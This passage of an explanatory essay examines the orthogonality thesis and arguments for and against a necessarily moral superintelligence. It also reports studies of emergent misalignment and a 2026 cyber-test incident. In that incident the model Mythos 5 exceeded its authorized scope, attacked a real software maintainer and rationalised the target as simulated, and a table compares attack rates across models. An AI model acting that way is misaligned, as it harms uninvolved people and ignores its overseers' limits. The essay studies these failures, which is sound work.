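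Philosophers still dispute Hume's theory, so Bostrom describes three ways in which the thesis could be true without it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override them. High intelligence might not require those beliefs. Or engineers might build a system that has nothing like human beliefs and desires but still pursues a goal effectively.

The argument so far concerns what is possible. Hume denies that a belief necessitates a desire, but he can accept that the two regularly occur together. People who learn that a mushroom is poisonous nearly always stop wanting to eat it, because nearly everyone already wants to live. If most AIs shared a desire, learning the same facts might lead most of them to form similar new desires too.

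Another kind of argument describes an agent without specifying its goal. Armstrong begins with AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Its definition is the same whatever earns the reward, so for any goal that we can measure and reward, there is a version of AIXI that pursues it. We can know this a priori, but it is a fact about a mathematical object, and no physical computer could run AIXI. Yudkowsky adds that even AIXI-tl, a version that a computer could in theory run, can only have goals that are functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to make it pursue the creation of diamonds rather than the reward for creating them.

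To get from AIXI to machines that could exist, Armstrong imagines a designer with AIXI's unlimited resources who wants an efficient real-world machine with some goal G. Anyone who thinks that no such machine can exist has to say that this designer would fail, and that a human society would also fail even with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive to succeed. Armstrong acknowledges that these claims, though they sound extraordinary, merely follow from the original denial and show how strong it is. The thought experiment can't rule out a hidden obstacle to building the machine, because the designer would fail if there were one.

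Yudkowsky has a more direct argument. Suppose aliens offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made. We could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty, and we would still grow food in the meantime. *Orthogonality*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the same argument about tiny titanium cubes. People who had to sell cubes to feed their families would keep making them even if they found cubes boring. If one mind can work out how to make cubes for payment, another could have the same calculations connected directly to its actions and make cubes for no further reason.

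Yudkowsky takes this to support a strong form of the thesis, on which pursuing a goal for its own sake is no harder for an intelligent agent than pursuing it for pay. The argument shows that making cubes for their own sake takes no skill that a paid cube-maker lacks, but not that a mind could keep such a goal while it learned and rewrote itself. Yudkowsky accepts that special difficulty in keeping some goals would count against the thesis, which he intends to be empirically true and not "true-by-definition". He also reports, with some doubt about the wording, that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives significant probability to the view that only some goals are stable in powerful systems that reflect on themselves. On that view, human-friendly goals might be unstable.

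Yudkowsky also argues from the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 specifications, any one of which could make "some mind has property P" true and "no mind has property P" false. He admits that this works for any property. The argument supports the existence of minds that want only to help people just as well as the existence of paperclip maximizers, and it does not show what share of possible or actual minds are of either kind.

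For AIs that people could build, Armstrong relies on more ordinary facts. Humans have had an enormous range of goals, so if we can build AIs with human abilities, we can probably build them with any goal that some human has had. For superintelligence, he imagines an "oracle", an AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A less intelligent AI with goal G could ask the oracle what each available action would lead to and choose the best one for G. Together they would form a superintelligent system with goal G. This works only if somebody can build an oracle that answers such questions for anyone. An opponent who believes that every superintelligence becomes moral would expect the oracle to refuse to help with an immoral plan. Armstrong calls the question of which motivations we could give an AI "mainly empirical".

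### Three theses under one name

People use "the orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims:

- **Possibility:** for more or less any final goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist.
- **Risk:** there is a substantial chance that the superintelligences people actually build will have goals that are dangerous to humans.
- **Independence:** we learn nothing about an AI's goals by learning how intelligent it is. In symbols, P(goal = *g* | intelligence = *i*) = P(goal = *g*) for every goal *g* and every level of intelligence *i*.

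The arguments from Hume and from constructed agents support only the possibility thesis. However, the name suggests the independence thesis, because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", and some of the main texts add to the confusion. Bostrom writes of "the independence of intelligence and final goals". Armstrong's abstract describes Bostrom as holding that goals and intelligence levels "are independent of each other", though the paper then argues about which agents "can exist". "Extremely little constraint" is also ambiguous. It could mean that intelligence makes few goals impossible, or that it hardly changes the probability of any goal. And when Armstrong concludes that we cannot rely on an agent being moral just because it is superintelligent, he might mean that superintelligence doesn't guarantee morality, or that a moral superintelligence is unlikely.

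Bostrom's other remarks show that he doesn't hold the independence thesis in its strict form. If very unintelligent systems can't have very complex goals, then learning that a system has a complex goal is evidence about its intelligence, and vice versa. He doesn't treat all goals as equally likely either. He thinks it would be easier to build an AI that counts sand than one with human-like values, and that we might predict an AI's goals from what its designers want, or from knowing that they copied it from a human brain.

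Some readers have nevertheless taken Bostrom to be making a stronger claim. David Denkenberger and colleagues, in a paper on the cost-effectiveness of resilient foods, cite him for the statement that an AI's goals are "essentially arbitrary". A critic who suspected that this reading was common ran two small, informal online polls. In the first, 14 of 16 respondents said the thesis implies that there is no relationship between intelligence and goals, or only an extremely weak one. But as somebody pointed out to the critic, they might have understood "no relationship" as "no strict logical implication", which would make their answer correct. In the second, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options that described theoretical possibility. That result is also doubtful, because an early comment called the statistical reading clearly false and may have put people off choosing it. The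 critic guessed that between 20 and 80 per cent of effective altruists (members of a movement with a strong interest in AI risk) who know the thesis take it to mean that intelligence and goals are independent, and 29 poll answers can't narrow that range much.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes a related criticism of how people use the standard example, the paperclip maximizer. It accepts that the example illustrates that intelligence does not guarantee human values. But it says people who use the example also tend to assume, without argument, that such a "dumb target" would remain stable while the machine kept reflecting and improving itself.

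### A thousand goals

Suppose there are 1,000 goals that a superintelligence could have, and only one of them is safe for humans. Many people would conclude that a superintelligence will almost certainly be unsafe. They would be right if the process that produces superintelligences were equally likely to produce each goal, because the chance of the safe goal would then be 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that developers want the safe goal and have a training process that produces it 90 per cent of the time. The remaining 10 per cent is spread evenly over the other 999 goals, so each has a chance of about 0.01 per cent. The list of possible goals and the truth of the possibility thesis are unchanged, but the chance of a safe superintelligence is now 900 times as high.

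The table adds two cases in which the chance of the safe goal depends on the system's intelligence. In every row, the 999 unsafe goals share the remaining probability equally.

| How training works | Chance of the safe goal, less intelligent systems | Chance of the safe goal, more intelligent systems | Possibility thesis | Independence thesis | Chance that a more intelligent system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
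| It picks goals at random | 0.1% | 0.1% | True | True | 99.9% |
| It favours the safe goal equally at every level | 90% | 90% | True | True | 10% |
| It works better on more intelligent systems | 50% | 99% | True | False | 1% |
| It works worse on more intelligent systems | 90% | 20% | True | False | 80% |

The possibility thesis is true in every row, so it can't help us decide which row we are in. The independence thesis doesn't settle the matter either, because it holds in the top two rows, where the danger is 99.9 per cent and 10 per cent, and fails in the bottom two, where the danger is 1 per cent and 80 per cent. Even if nearly all possible goals are bad, the goals AI systems actually get may not be, just as very few printed books are gibberish although nearly all the strings of letters a press can print are. To get from independence to near-certain disaster, we need a bridge premise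 about how companies train AI systems, namely that they in effect draw goals at random from a list that is almost entirely bad.

Even if we give every goal an equal probability because we know nothing about training, the chance of a safe outcome depends on how we count the goals. Suppose we divide the one safe goal into 500 variants, such as slightly different ways of caring about people, and leave the other 999 goals as they are. The chance of a safe outcome rises from 1 in 1,000 to 500 in 1,499, or about 33 per cent, although we have learned nothing new about AI.

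Even in the 90 per cent case, the remaining 10 per cent chance that a superintelligence has a dangerous goal is a substantial risk by any ordinary standard, so someone who expects AI to turn out well can still accept the risk thesis. Defending the thesis requires evidence about developers, training methods and the behaviour of trained systems that supports a probability of 10 per cent rather than, say, one in a million.

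### What possibility is enough for

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can reply that they never offered it as a forecast. Yudkowsky contrasts it with "inevitablist" theses, such as the claim that an AI built to make paperclips would reflect on its goal, reject it as stupid, and come to value all sapient life. If Anyone Builds It presents the thesis as an answer to people who feel a superintelligence would be too smart to pursue something pointless. Some scholars do make inevitablist claims. Armstrong cites András Kornai, who starts from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of other agents.

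A possible exception is enough to refute a claim of necessity, provided that it is possible in the relevant sense. If someone calls an intelligent paperclip maximizer a contradiction in terms, a coherent description of one refutes them. Refuting the claim that the laws of nature rule it out requires showing that such a machine could physically exist, so Armstrong's arguments about real-world agents matter more here than Hume's theory. An optimist could also define "superintelligence" so that nothing immoral qualifies, but that definition wouldn't make the paperclip maximizer any less capable.

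The defence is sound, but it leaves the thesis with a modest role. Armstrong writes that its relevance for AI designers is "mainly limited to a warning" that they can't count on intelligence to supply good goals and must work to instil them. He expects designers to aim for a narrow range of goals, and thinks they may miss, or hit their target and then realize it wasn't what they wanted. The thesis doesn't establish how often they will miss, and Yudkowsky points out that it equally implies that a nice AI is possible.

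If Anyone Builds It states that the thesis has no bearing on how hard it is to create an AI with a particular goal. Yudkowsky and Soares do think it is very hard to create a safe one, but they argue for this separately. They argue that gradient descent, which developers use to adjust a model's parameters in small steps to improve its performance, makes it disproportionately easy to instil only "complex, weird, and unintended" preferences. If that argument is right, we are near the top or the bottom of the table, and anyone who disputes that has to dispute the argument about gradient descent.

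An optimist can accept the possibility thesis without becoming less optimistic. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* grants that orthogonality is logically possible but calls it "almost certainly wrong as a prediction" about superintelligences descended from large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots.

### Intelligence and values in real systems

Jessica Taylor, a critic of the thesis, gives a simple case in which an AI's goals and ability are related. In a comment on *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, she considers training an AI to play the video game Minecraft. Rewarding it only for beating the game fails in practice, presumably because an untrained player almost never wins and so almost never receives a reward. Rewarding it for exploring and collecting resources works much better, although those aren't what the developers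 ultimately want. An AI that plays well after this training is more likely to have learned to value exploring than winning. Its ability is therefore evidence about its goals, contrary to the independence thesis, but those goals aren't the ones the developers intended. The possibility thesis is unaffected, because some other method might produce an excellent player that cares only about winning.

Heylighen (2026) makes a more ambitious argument against the thesis in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, claiming that real intelligence and values can't be separated. He starts with living things. Animals evolved to perceive what matters for their survival, so their perception already involves valuing some things over others. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, the bitter taste serves as both a dislike and a prediction of poison.

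He then argues that machines need values for a similar reason. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game has about 60 turns, which makes 30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. No computer could examine them all, and the real world offers far more possibilities than chess. An intelligent system must therefore ignore nearly everything except what is relevant, and the difficulty of doing this is known as the frame problem. According to Heylighen, values do this filtering, and language models acquire both their values and their knowledge from human writing. He thinks a very intelligent language model asked to design a system that maximized paperclip production would never propose using human flesh as raw material, because nothing it had learned would make that a plausible next step.

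Heylighen contradicts the independence thesis. If he is right, learning that a language model is highly capable gives us reason to think that it has absorbed many human values. He also rejects the risk thesis for language models, and calls the scenarios in which they exterminate humanity "astronomically implausible". He objects that separating intelligence from values, though convenient in mathematical models, is unrealistic, but he doesn't claim that an intelligent agent with a bizarre goal is a contradiction.

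An agent needs some way to judge what is relevant, but those judgments can serve whatever final goal it has. If the frame problem meant that every competent agent needed a rich set of values to judge relevance, perhaps no physical machine could be both very intelligent and devoted to paperclips, and Armstrong's version of the possibility thesis would be false. But chess programs defeat the best human players without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences. They concentrate on promising moves by estimating how likely each position is to lead to a win, and this filter serves a single goal. Heylighen could answer that chess is a closed world with fixed rules. However, people who make titanium cubes for money notice what is relevant to making cubes in the open world, without valuing cubes for their own sake.

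Heylighen's case against the risk thesis depends on how companies train their models. On his account, knowledge and decent values go together in language models because both come from the same human texts, and because developers then reward answers that people like. Different training could weaken that link. He warns that forcing a model to maximize one measure would encourage it to exploit loopholes, and that if people let AI agents copy themselves with variations, selection could give them values that conflict with ours. He considers such agents potentially very dangerous because they would be intelligent, so he too accepts that a highly intelligent system can have harmful goals.

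## Arguments that a superintelligence must be morally good

Heylighen's optimism is limited to language models trained on human writing. Other optimists argue that any superintelligence would necessarily, or at least very probably, be morally good. One argument starts from the definition of superintelligence, a second from theories about the nature of morality, and a third from how people and machines learn.

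### Ethics as one of the domains

If a superintelligence outperforms humans in every domain, and ethics is a domain, it seems to follow that a superintelligence would be better than us at ethics. Here is the argument written out, with the kind of support each premise needs:

1. A superintelligence far exceeds humans in every domain of reasoning. (Definitional)
2. Ethics is one of those domains. (Definitional, if the speaker stipulates it)
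3. Anything that far exceeds humans at ethical reasoning will recognize that making paperclips doesn't justify killing people. (Philosophical)
4. Anything that recognizes this will act accordingly. (Philosophical as a claim about every possible mind, empirical as a claim about the machines people build)
5. The AI that some company builds will be a superintelligence in this sense. (Empirical)

Therefore, that AI will not kill people to make paperclips.

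The first premise is stronger than the usual definition, which covers "nearly every" domain and so allows ethics to be an exception. A speaker can stipulate "every" instead, but that makes the bridge premise at the end harder to establish. Under that definition, an AI that surpassed every scientist, general and programmer but reasoned badly about ethics would not count as a superintelligence, so the argument would give us no reason to think we were safe from it.

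Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use similar considerations for a more modest purpose, to show that the standard argument for existential risk from AI (the risk that it destroys humanity) is unsound. As they reconstruct it, the argument has two premises, the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think each premise is true in some sense of "intelligence", but that no single sense makes both true. They say we believe the premise about control because we imagine something like a human mind with more of everything, which they call general intelligence, and we believe the orthogonality thesis because we think of intelligence as skill at finding means to a given end, which they call instrumental intelligence.

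Müller and Cannon attach subscripts to the word "intelligence", much as Chalmers recommends, and then try each sense in both premises, the orthogonality thesis and the claim that we could lose control of a superintelligence. If we mean general intelligence throughout, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. Humans can reflect on their goals, and a person brought up to care only about counting sand could come to think that this was a mistake. If we mean instrumental intelligence throughout, the loss of control becomes doubtful. AlphaZero plays chess and Go far better than any human but has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to take account of facts outside the game, such as that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who also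 decides which battles are worth fighting. They see no reason why a machine that can think like the general wouldn't also ask whether its own goals are any good.

Even if Müller and Cannon are right, a superintelligence might still be bad. They conclude only that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligence. They add that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

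Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he expects a machine with great instrumental intelligence to be able to think about anything we can, including ethics.

Much of the disagreement concerns an imaginary Go program with superhuman intelligence. Müller and Cannon complain that, in the usual stories about AI risk, this program can arrive at the thought that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but not that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Häggström answers that the program can consider both thoughts, and that whether it accepts them depends on whether they are true, since intelligence also helps an agent avoid false beliefs. If "better" means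 "leads to more wins at Go", keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins, so the program is right to reject the claim that it is.

Häggström also explains why an AI that reflected on its final goal would usually keep it. To compare two goals it needs a standard, and the only standard it has is its present goal. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would therefore choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which is normally the one it already has. He describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to smash the machine and destroy paperclips wherever it finds them, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The machine would then change its final goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

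Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* disputes the fourth premise, that moral insight leads to moral conduct. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, but not from skill in moral reasoning. Its defenders can therefore accept that a superintelligence would write better ethics papers than any philosopher and give the best answers to questions about what one ought to do. The superintelligence might still not care about doing what it ought to do.

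Müller and Cannon anticipate this reply, but regard it as an additional assumption that needs defending. They say an AI without moral motivation may have no motivation at all, and ask whether it would then be dangerous. But the paperclip maximizer has a very strong motivation that isn't moral. They are right that anyone who *predicts* that a superintelligence will lack moral motivation needs an argument, but Dung only needs it to be possible for an AI to be both highly skilled and indifferent to morality.

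A better objection is that people do revise their final goals after thinking about them. Dung offers two explanations of why machines might not. Perhaps our real final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, and we don't revise these either. Or perhaps training fixes an AI's goals through a process separate from its reasoning, which may not be how humans get theirs. The first explanation leaves open whether an AI would act on its final goals. Hunger strikers still have the drive to eat but refuse food on principle, and an AI that overrode its desire for paperclips in the same way would be safe enough. The second explanation is more promising, but it is an empirical claim about how companies build AI systems.

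### Moral truth and the will to act on it

Häggström's Go program rejects the claim about promises because "better" refers to its own goal. If there are objective moral truths, "better" could have a meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's goal, and the program might learn that promises matter. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, had already considered moral realism as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis. The argument needs several other views as well:

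1. Some moral claims are objectively true. (Philosophical; this is moral realism)
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out which ones are true. (Philosophical)
3. A superintelligence will find out. (Partly empirical, since an agent may never investigate a question that it could answer)
4. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. (Philosophical; this is a strong form of moral internalism)
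5. In a superintelligence, this motivation will outweigh any other. (Philosophical or empirical, depending on the defence)

Therefore, a superintelligence will act morally.

In his reply to Müller and Cannon, Häggström calls the combination of views that would force a superintelligence to act on objective morality the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it is true, but concedes that it would defeat most of what he says about the paperclip maximizer. His claim that the machine would keep its goal assumes that such a goal can be stable, and the Tall Order implies that it can't. He admits that this makes his argument slightly circular.

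The main premises are reasonably popular. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both (0.65 × 0.41 ≈ 0.27). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably smaller. These figures don't show whether the views are true, but they make it hard to claim that the conclusion follows from the meaning of "intelligent".

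Moral realism doesn't guarantee that intelligence leads to moral truth. A realist can argue that an AI capable of taking over the world would have to master mathematics, and that an agent able to discover truths about numbers, which nobody can see or touch, should be able to discover moral truths similarly. But a false mathematical claim often leads to a contradiction, whereas a false moral view may be consistent. If reasoning only makes an agent's views more coherent, agents that start with different values may end up with different coherent moralities, most of them false. The realist has to claim that reasoning can do more than make views coherent, and that it would do so in a machine with unfamiliar starting values.

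### What internalism rules out

Dung grants the strong form of internalism for the sake of argument. Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and even then a stronger motivation may override the moral one. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal, so the weaker view gives the optimist's argument much less support.

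The usual objection to internalism is the amoralist, someone who understands morality very well and gives good ethical advice but feels no inclination to act on it. Some psychopaths may be like this. Strong internalists usually accept that there can be such people, and deny only that they make genuine moral judgements. According to R. M. Hare, an amoralist who says "I ought to" may be using "ought" as if in inverted commas. Other internalists say that amoralists aren't fully competent with moral words. On these accounts, amoralists fall short because their judgements don't motivate them, not because they lack intelligence.

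Dung then imagines a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies that this AI was not making a sincere moral judgement. Dung calls this "not comforting", since it doesn't imply that the AI is impossible or that it would do anything differently.

Internalism is the claim that □(J → M), where J is "the AI sincerely judges that it ought to spare us" and M is "the AI is motivated to spare us". It lets us infer M from J, but also not-J from not-M. The optimist has to establish J first, and the AI's intelligence, which the optimist offers as evidence, isn't enough. Intelligence supplies only things that the amoralist also has, such as knowledge of what an act will cause and skill in predicting what people will condemn. If sincere judgement also requires motivation, we can't be sure that an intelligent AI makes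 sincere moral judgements until we know what motivates it.

An optimist may answer that failing to make genuine moral judgements is a failure of intelligence, so an AI that doesn't make them is not a superintelligence. But then we would have to examine an AI's motives before we could call it a superintelligence.

Dung's reply does not apply to some stronger views. A philosopher might hold that anyone who fully understood why suffering is bad would be moved to prevent it, and might mean this as a claim about how minds work rather than about when to use the word "judgement". If we can define full understanding without mentioning motivation, this view does rule out an AI that has this understanding and remains indifferent. Häggström's argument needs a view of this kind, because his version of internalism compels an intelligent agent to act. An opponent then has to argue that the view is false.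 Human amoralists are some evidence against it, but its defenders can say that amoralists don't fully understand why suffering is bad, even if they talk about it fluently. To avoid circularity, the defenders would need a test of full understanding that doesn't depend on whether the person acts well.

### Korsgaard on agency

Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) connects morality with agency rather than with moral judgement. According to Korsgaard, a creature that can reflect on its impulses needs reasons before it can act on them. It gets these reasons from the roles in which it values itself, such as being a parent or a teacher, and it needs such roles only because it is reflective. So if it values anything, it must value its own reflective nature, which Korsgaard calls its humanity. She adds that reasons are public, like the meanings of words, so the creature must also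 value the humanity of others. If the argument works, an agent that kills people to make paperclips violates a commitment it has simply because it acts.

Whether Dung's reply covers this depends on what "agent" means. If an agent is a creature that reflectively endorses its reasons, the paperclip maximizer may not be one, but it could still be dangerous. David Enoch raised a general form of this objection in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Someone who hears that all agents are committed to morality can ask why they should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", which is much like an agent but lacks that commitment.

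If "agent" just means something that plans and acts effectively, we can't answer Korsgaard's argument by saying that the paperclip maximizer isn't an agent. The argument's weakest step is probably the inference that anyone who values anything must value their own reflective nature. A paperclip maximizer could value its ability to reflect just because it helps it make paperclips, and that wouldn't give it a reason to value the same ability in us.

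Even a sound version of the argument would establish only what agents are committed to, and people often violate their commitments. Korsgaard allows for this by treating bad action as defective, not impossible. To predict that a superintelligence will be good, we would also need the premise that superintelligences avoid this defect. Whether they do depends at least partly on how they come to be.

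### When morality is bad for humans

An AI that obeyed objective morality might still be a disaster for us. Bostrom, as Häggström recalls, considered the possibility that morality requires maximizing pleasure. A superintelligence would then have moral reasons to turn all available matter, including human brains, into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way and let the AI convert almost everything else. But the compromise requires that we can choose the AI's values, which we couldn't do if the Tall Order were true.

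Häggström concludes that the Tall Order lowers the risk from superintelligence without removing it. Suppose the Tall Order has a probability of 0.3, and the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if it is false and zero if it is true. The overall risk is then 14 per cent (0.7 × 20). The possibility of hedonium is a reason to put the risk above zero even if the Tall Order is true.

### Learning ethics along with everything else

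Dung suggests that critics of the orthogonality thesis should try to show that an agent needs particular final goals in order to have, or learn, certain abilities. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, proposes something close to this. His hypothesis is that an agent can't fully develop its sensitivity to evidence without also developing its sensitivity to ethical considerations. If so, developers couldn't easily remove an AI's ethical sensitivity without seriously damaging its general intelligence. An argument for optimism based on the hypothesis would need these premises:

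1. In humans, ethical learning and general learning depend on each other. (Empirical)
2. AI systems can't become superintelligent in a way that avoids this dependence. (Empirical)
3. Ethical sensitivity includes responding appropriately to ethical considerations, as well as detecting them. (Definitional, in Railton's usage)
4. An AI that is able to respond appropriately will usually do so. (Empirical)

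Therefore, a superintelligence will probably act well.

Dung answers Railton, and also Müller and Cannon, by distinguishing moral reasoning from moral motivation. The distinction doesn't quite fit Railton, whose definition of ethical sensitivity already includes responding appropriately. But it does show why the argument needs its fourth premise, because Railton defines this sensitivity as a capacity, and an agent can have a capacity without using it.

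Some of Railton's evidence comes from polls of his students about runaway trolleys. Most people say it would be wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five workers. Some psychologists attribute this to an automatic aversion to killing with one's own muscular force. Railton asked his students about beckoning to the man from a distance instead, so that he would step in front of the trolley. Between 60 and 70 per cent still objected, although nobody would touch him. In another case, waving five workers off the track would also bring one bystander onto it, and 70 to 90 per cent approved. Most students said they would trust a roommate less after learning that the roommate had pushed or beckoned, but not after learning that the roommate had waved. Railton infers that they were using a general understanding of people to imagine what sort of person would do such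 a thing.

These informal polls support the idea that ethical judgement depends on general intelligence. The optimistic argument requires the converse, that general intelligence depends on ethics. Railton's evidence for this is mainly about psychopaths, who tend to have trouble with attention, impulse control, and foreseeing bad outcomes for themselves as well as for others. But he acknowledges that manipulative people can be intelligent and achieve considerable long-term success by exploiting others. He replies that being able to exploit a community of inquirers is different from being able to build one, and that communities learn most when their members cooperate.

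Railton also thinks a superintelligence should be able to see that humans are worth more as partners than as "peons or fodder". Whether we are worth more as partners depends on what we could offer it. AI systems might learn a great deal by cooperating with one another and gain very little from cooperating with us. Railton says "we can only speculate", and he places some of his hope in people raising intelligent machines socially.

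Existing systems show that some great abilities don't require ethics. Dung notes that developers can train a system to excel at maximizing almost any reward, such as a video game score, and that systems often exploit badly chosen rewards competently, for example by moving in circles to collect points. He leaves open whether the same holds for a superintelligence's wide range of real-world abilities. If it doesn't, Railton's hypothesis might be right for superintelligences even though it is wrong for game-playing programs.

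A proposal posted on internet forums in 2025 offers a way to look for a connection between intelligence and moral goodness. Its premise is that people are likely to give an AI goals such as "improve human wellbeing", and that the AI would have to investigate what wellbeing is. For example, an AI told to raise long-term productivity in the nineteenth century might at first endorse slavery, then learn that innovation depends on people being free. The prediction is that as AI systems become better at reasoning, they will reach increasingly similar and recognizably ethical conclusions about such goals, even if their training included no moral information.

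This would be a real test, because the systems might not agree. But language models learn from human writing, which is full of moral opinions, so agreement among today's models may only show that they learned from the same texts. A fair test would need models that differ in ability but were trained on the same data, with no moral opinions in it. A positive result would apply only to AIs that already have a goal concerning human good, since a paperclip maximizer has no similar reason to find out what wellbeing is. The researchers would also have to observe what the systems do, as well as what they conclude.

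### Truth, beauty and goodness

*ASI motives and the ontonormative goods (re IABIED's core argument)*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, falls between an argument from definitions and one from evidence. It replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's book by claiming that any artificial superintelligence (ASI) would come to value the true, the beautiful and the good. The essay argues that an ASI would value truth because it needs accurate beliefs to act effectively, and beauty because beautiful theories tend to be simpler and to apply more widely. It would value the good because it has to keep itself going, which makes some things good for it and others bad, and this distinction shapes everything it thinks about.

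The argument about truth is plausible, but a paperclip maximizer would need accurate beliefs too. The argument about goodness uses "good" to mean both "helps the system to keep going" and "morally good". The need to survive explains why a superintelligence would care about what helps it to keep going, as a tapeworm in some sense does. The essay claims that concern for what is morally good grows out of this, as it supposedly did in people, and isn't purely instrumental. But humans evolved as social animals that depended on one another, and the essay gives no reason to expect an AI without this history to develop the same way.

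The essay is also inconsistent about how strong its claim is. It appeals to the "definitional qualities of ASI" and says the shared values are "necessarily present", yet it concedes that "none of this is deductive or irrefutable reasoning". It also concedes that a superintelligence with these values might still not produce good outcomes for humans. With both concessions, the claim is a conjecture compatible with nearly everything pessimists fear.

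### Conduct in trained systems

Research on "emergent misalignment" gives some support to the idea that an AI learns its values as a connected whole. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including statements that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was the same. The model seems to have learned something general about what kind of assistant to be.

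The result gives less support to the claim that intelligence requires ethics, because it links one kind of conduct to another, and bad conduct spreads as readily as good. Railton's hypothesis suggests that removing an AI's ethical sensitivity should be difficult and should reduce its general ability. But a few thousand examples were enough to make the model's conduct worse, and it could still hold a conversation and write programs. A direct test of the hypothesis would measure how much general ability a model loses as its conduct gets worse.

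An incident in July 2026 provides evidence about a much more capable model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times to test how well AI agents using several models could solve it. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorized action on the live internet against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test, though UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

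Mythos 5 had described its target as simulated, so it might have stopped if it had known the target was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in a simulation without internet access. They took the summary of earlier work that the model had when it attacked, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it about the situation. When asked, after about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But when allowed to continue, it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

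The model could therefore change course. An instruction usually made it do so, but information about the harm did not. This fits Dung's description of a system that gives the right answer when asked and then acts against it. A strong internalist can say that Mythos 5 never sincerely judged the attack to be wrong, but this makes no difference to the maintainer.

The gap may also lie partly in the model's judgement. Mythos 5 often wrote in its reasoning during the task that the maintainer was simulated, and it sometimes gave the same answer when asked directly. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification for this conclusion, and found none that favoured the opposite conclusion. They think this is evidence of "motivated reasoning", probably in favour of completing the task. If they are right, the model wasn't always acting against what it believed at the time.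 But Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so this explanation doesn't support the view that greater intelligence brings better moral judgement.

The incident also bears on Müller and Cannon's doubt that a machine could look beyond the frame of its task without starting to question its goals. To complete the assignment it already had, Mythos 5 looked beyond the simulated network it was supposed to attack.

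Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see whether other models behave similarly. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason found in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
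| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low rate of attempted attacks isn't always a sign of good values. GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack, but mostly because it expected to fail. Among the OpenAI models, the rate rose with capability, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Among the Anthropic models, it rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and then fell almost to zero in later models. These results don't suggest that conduct improves steadily with capability, and the fall at Anthropic could be due to changes in training.

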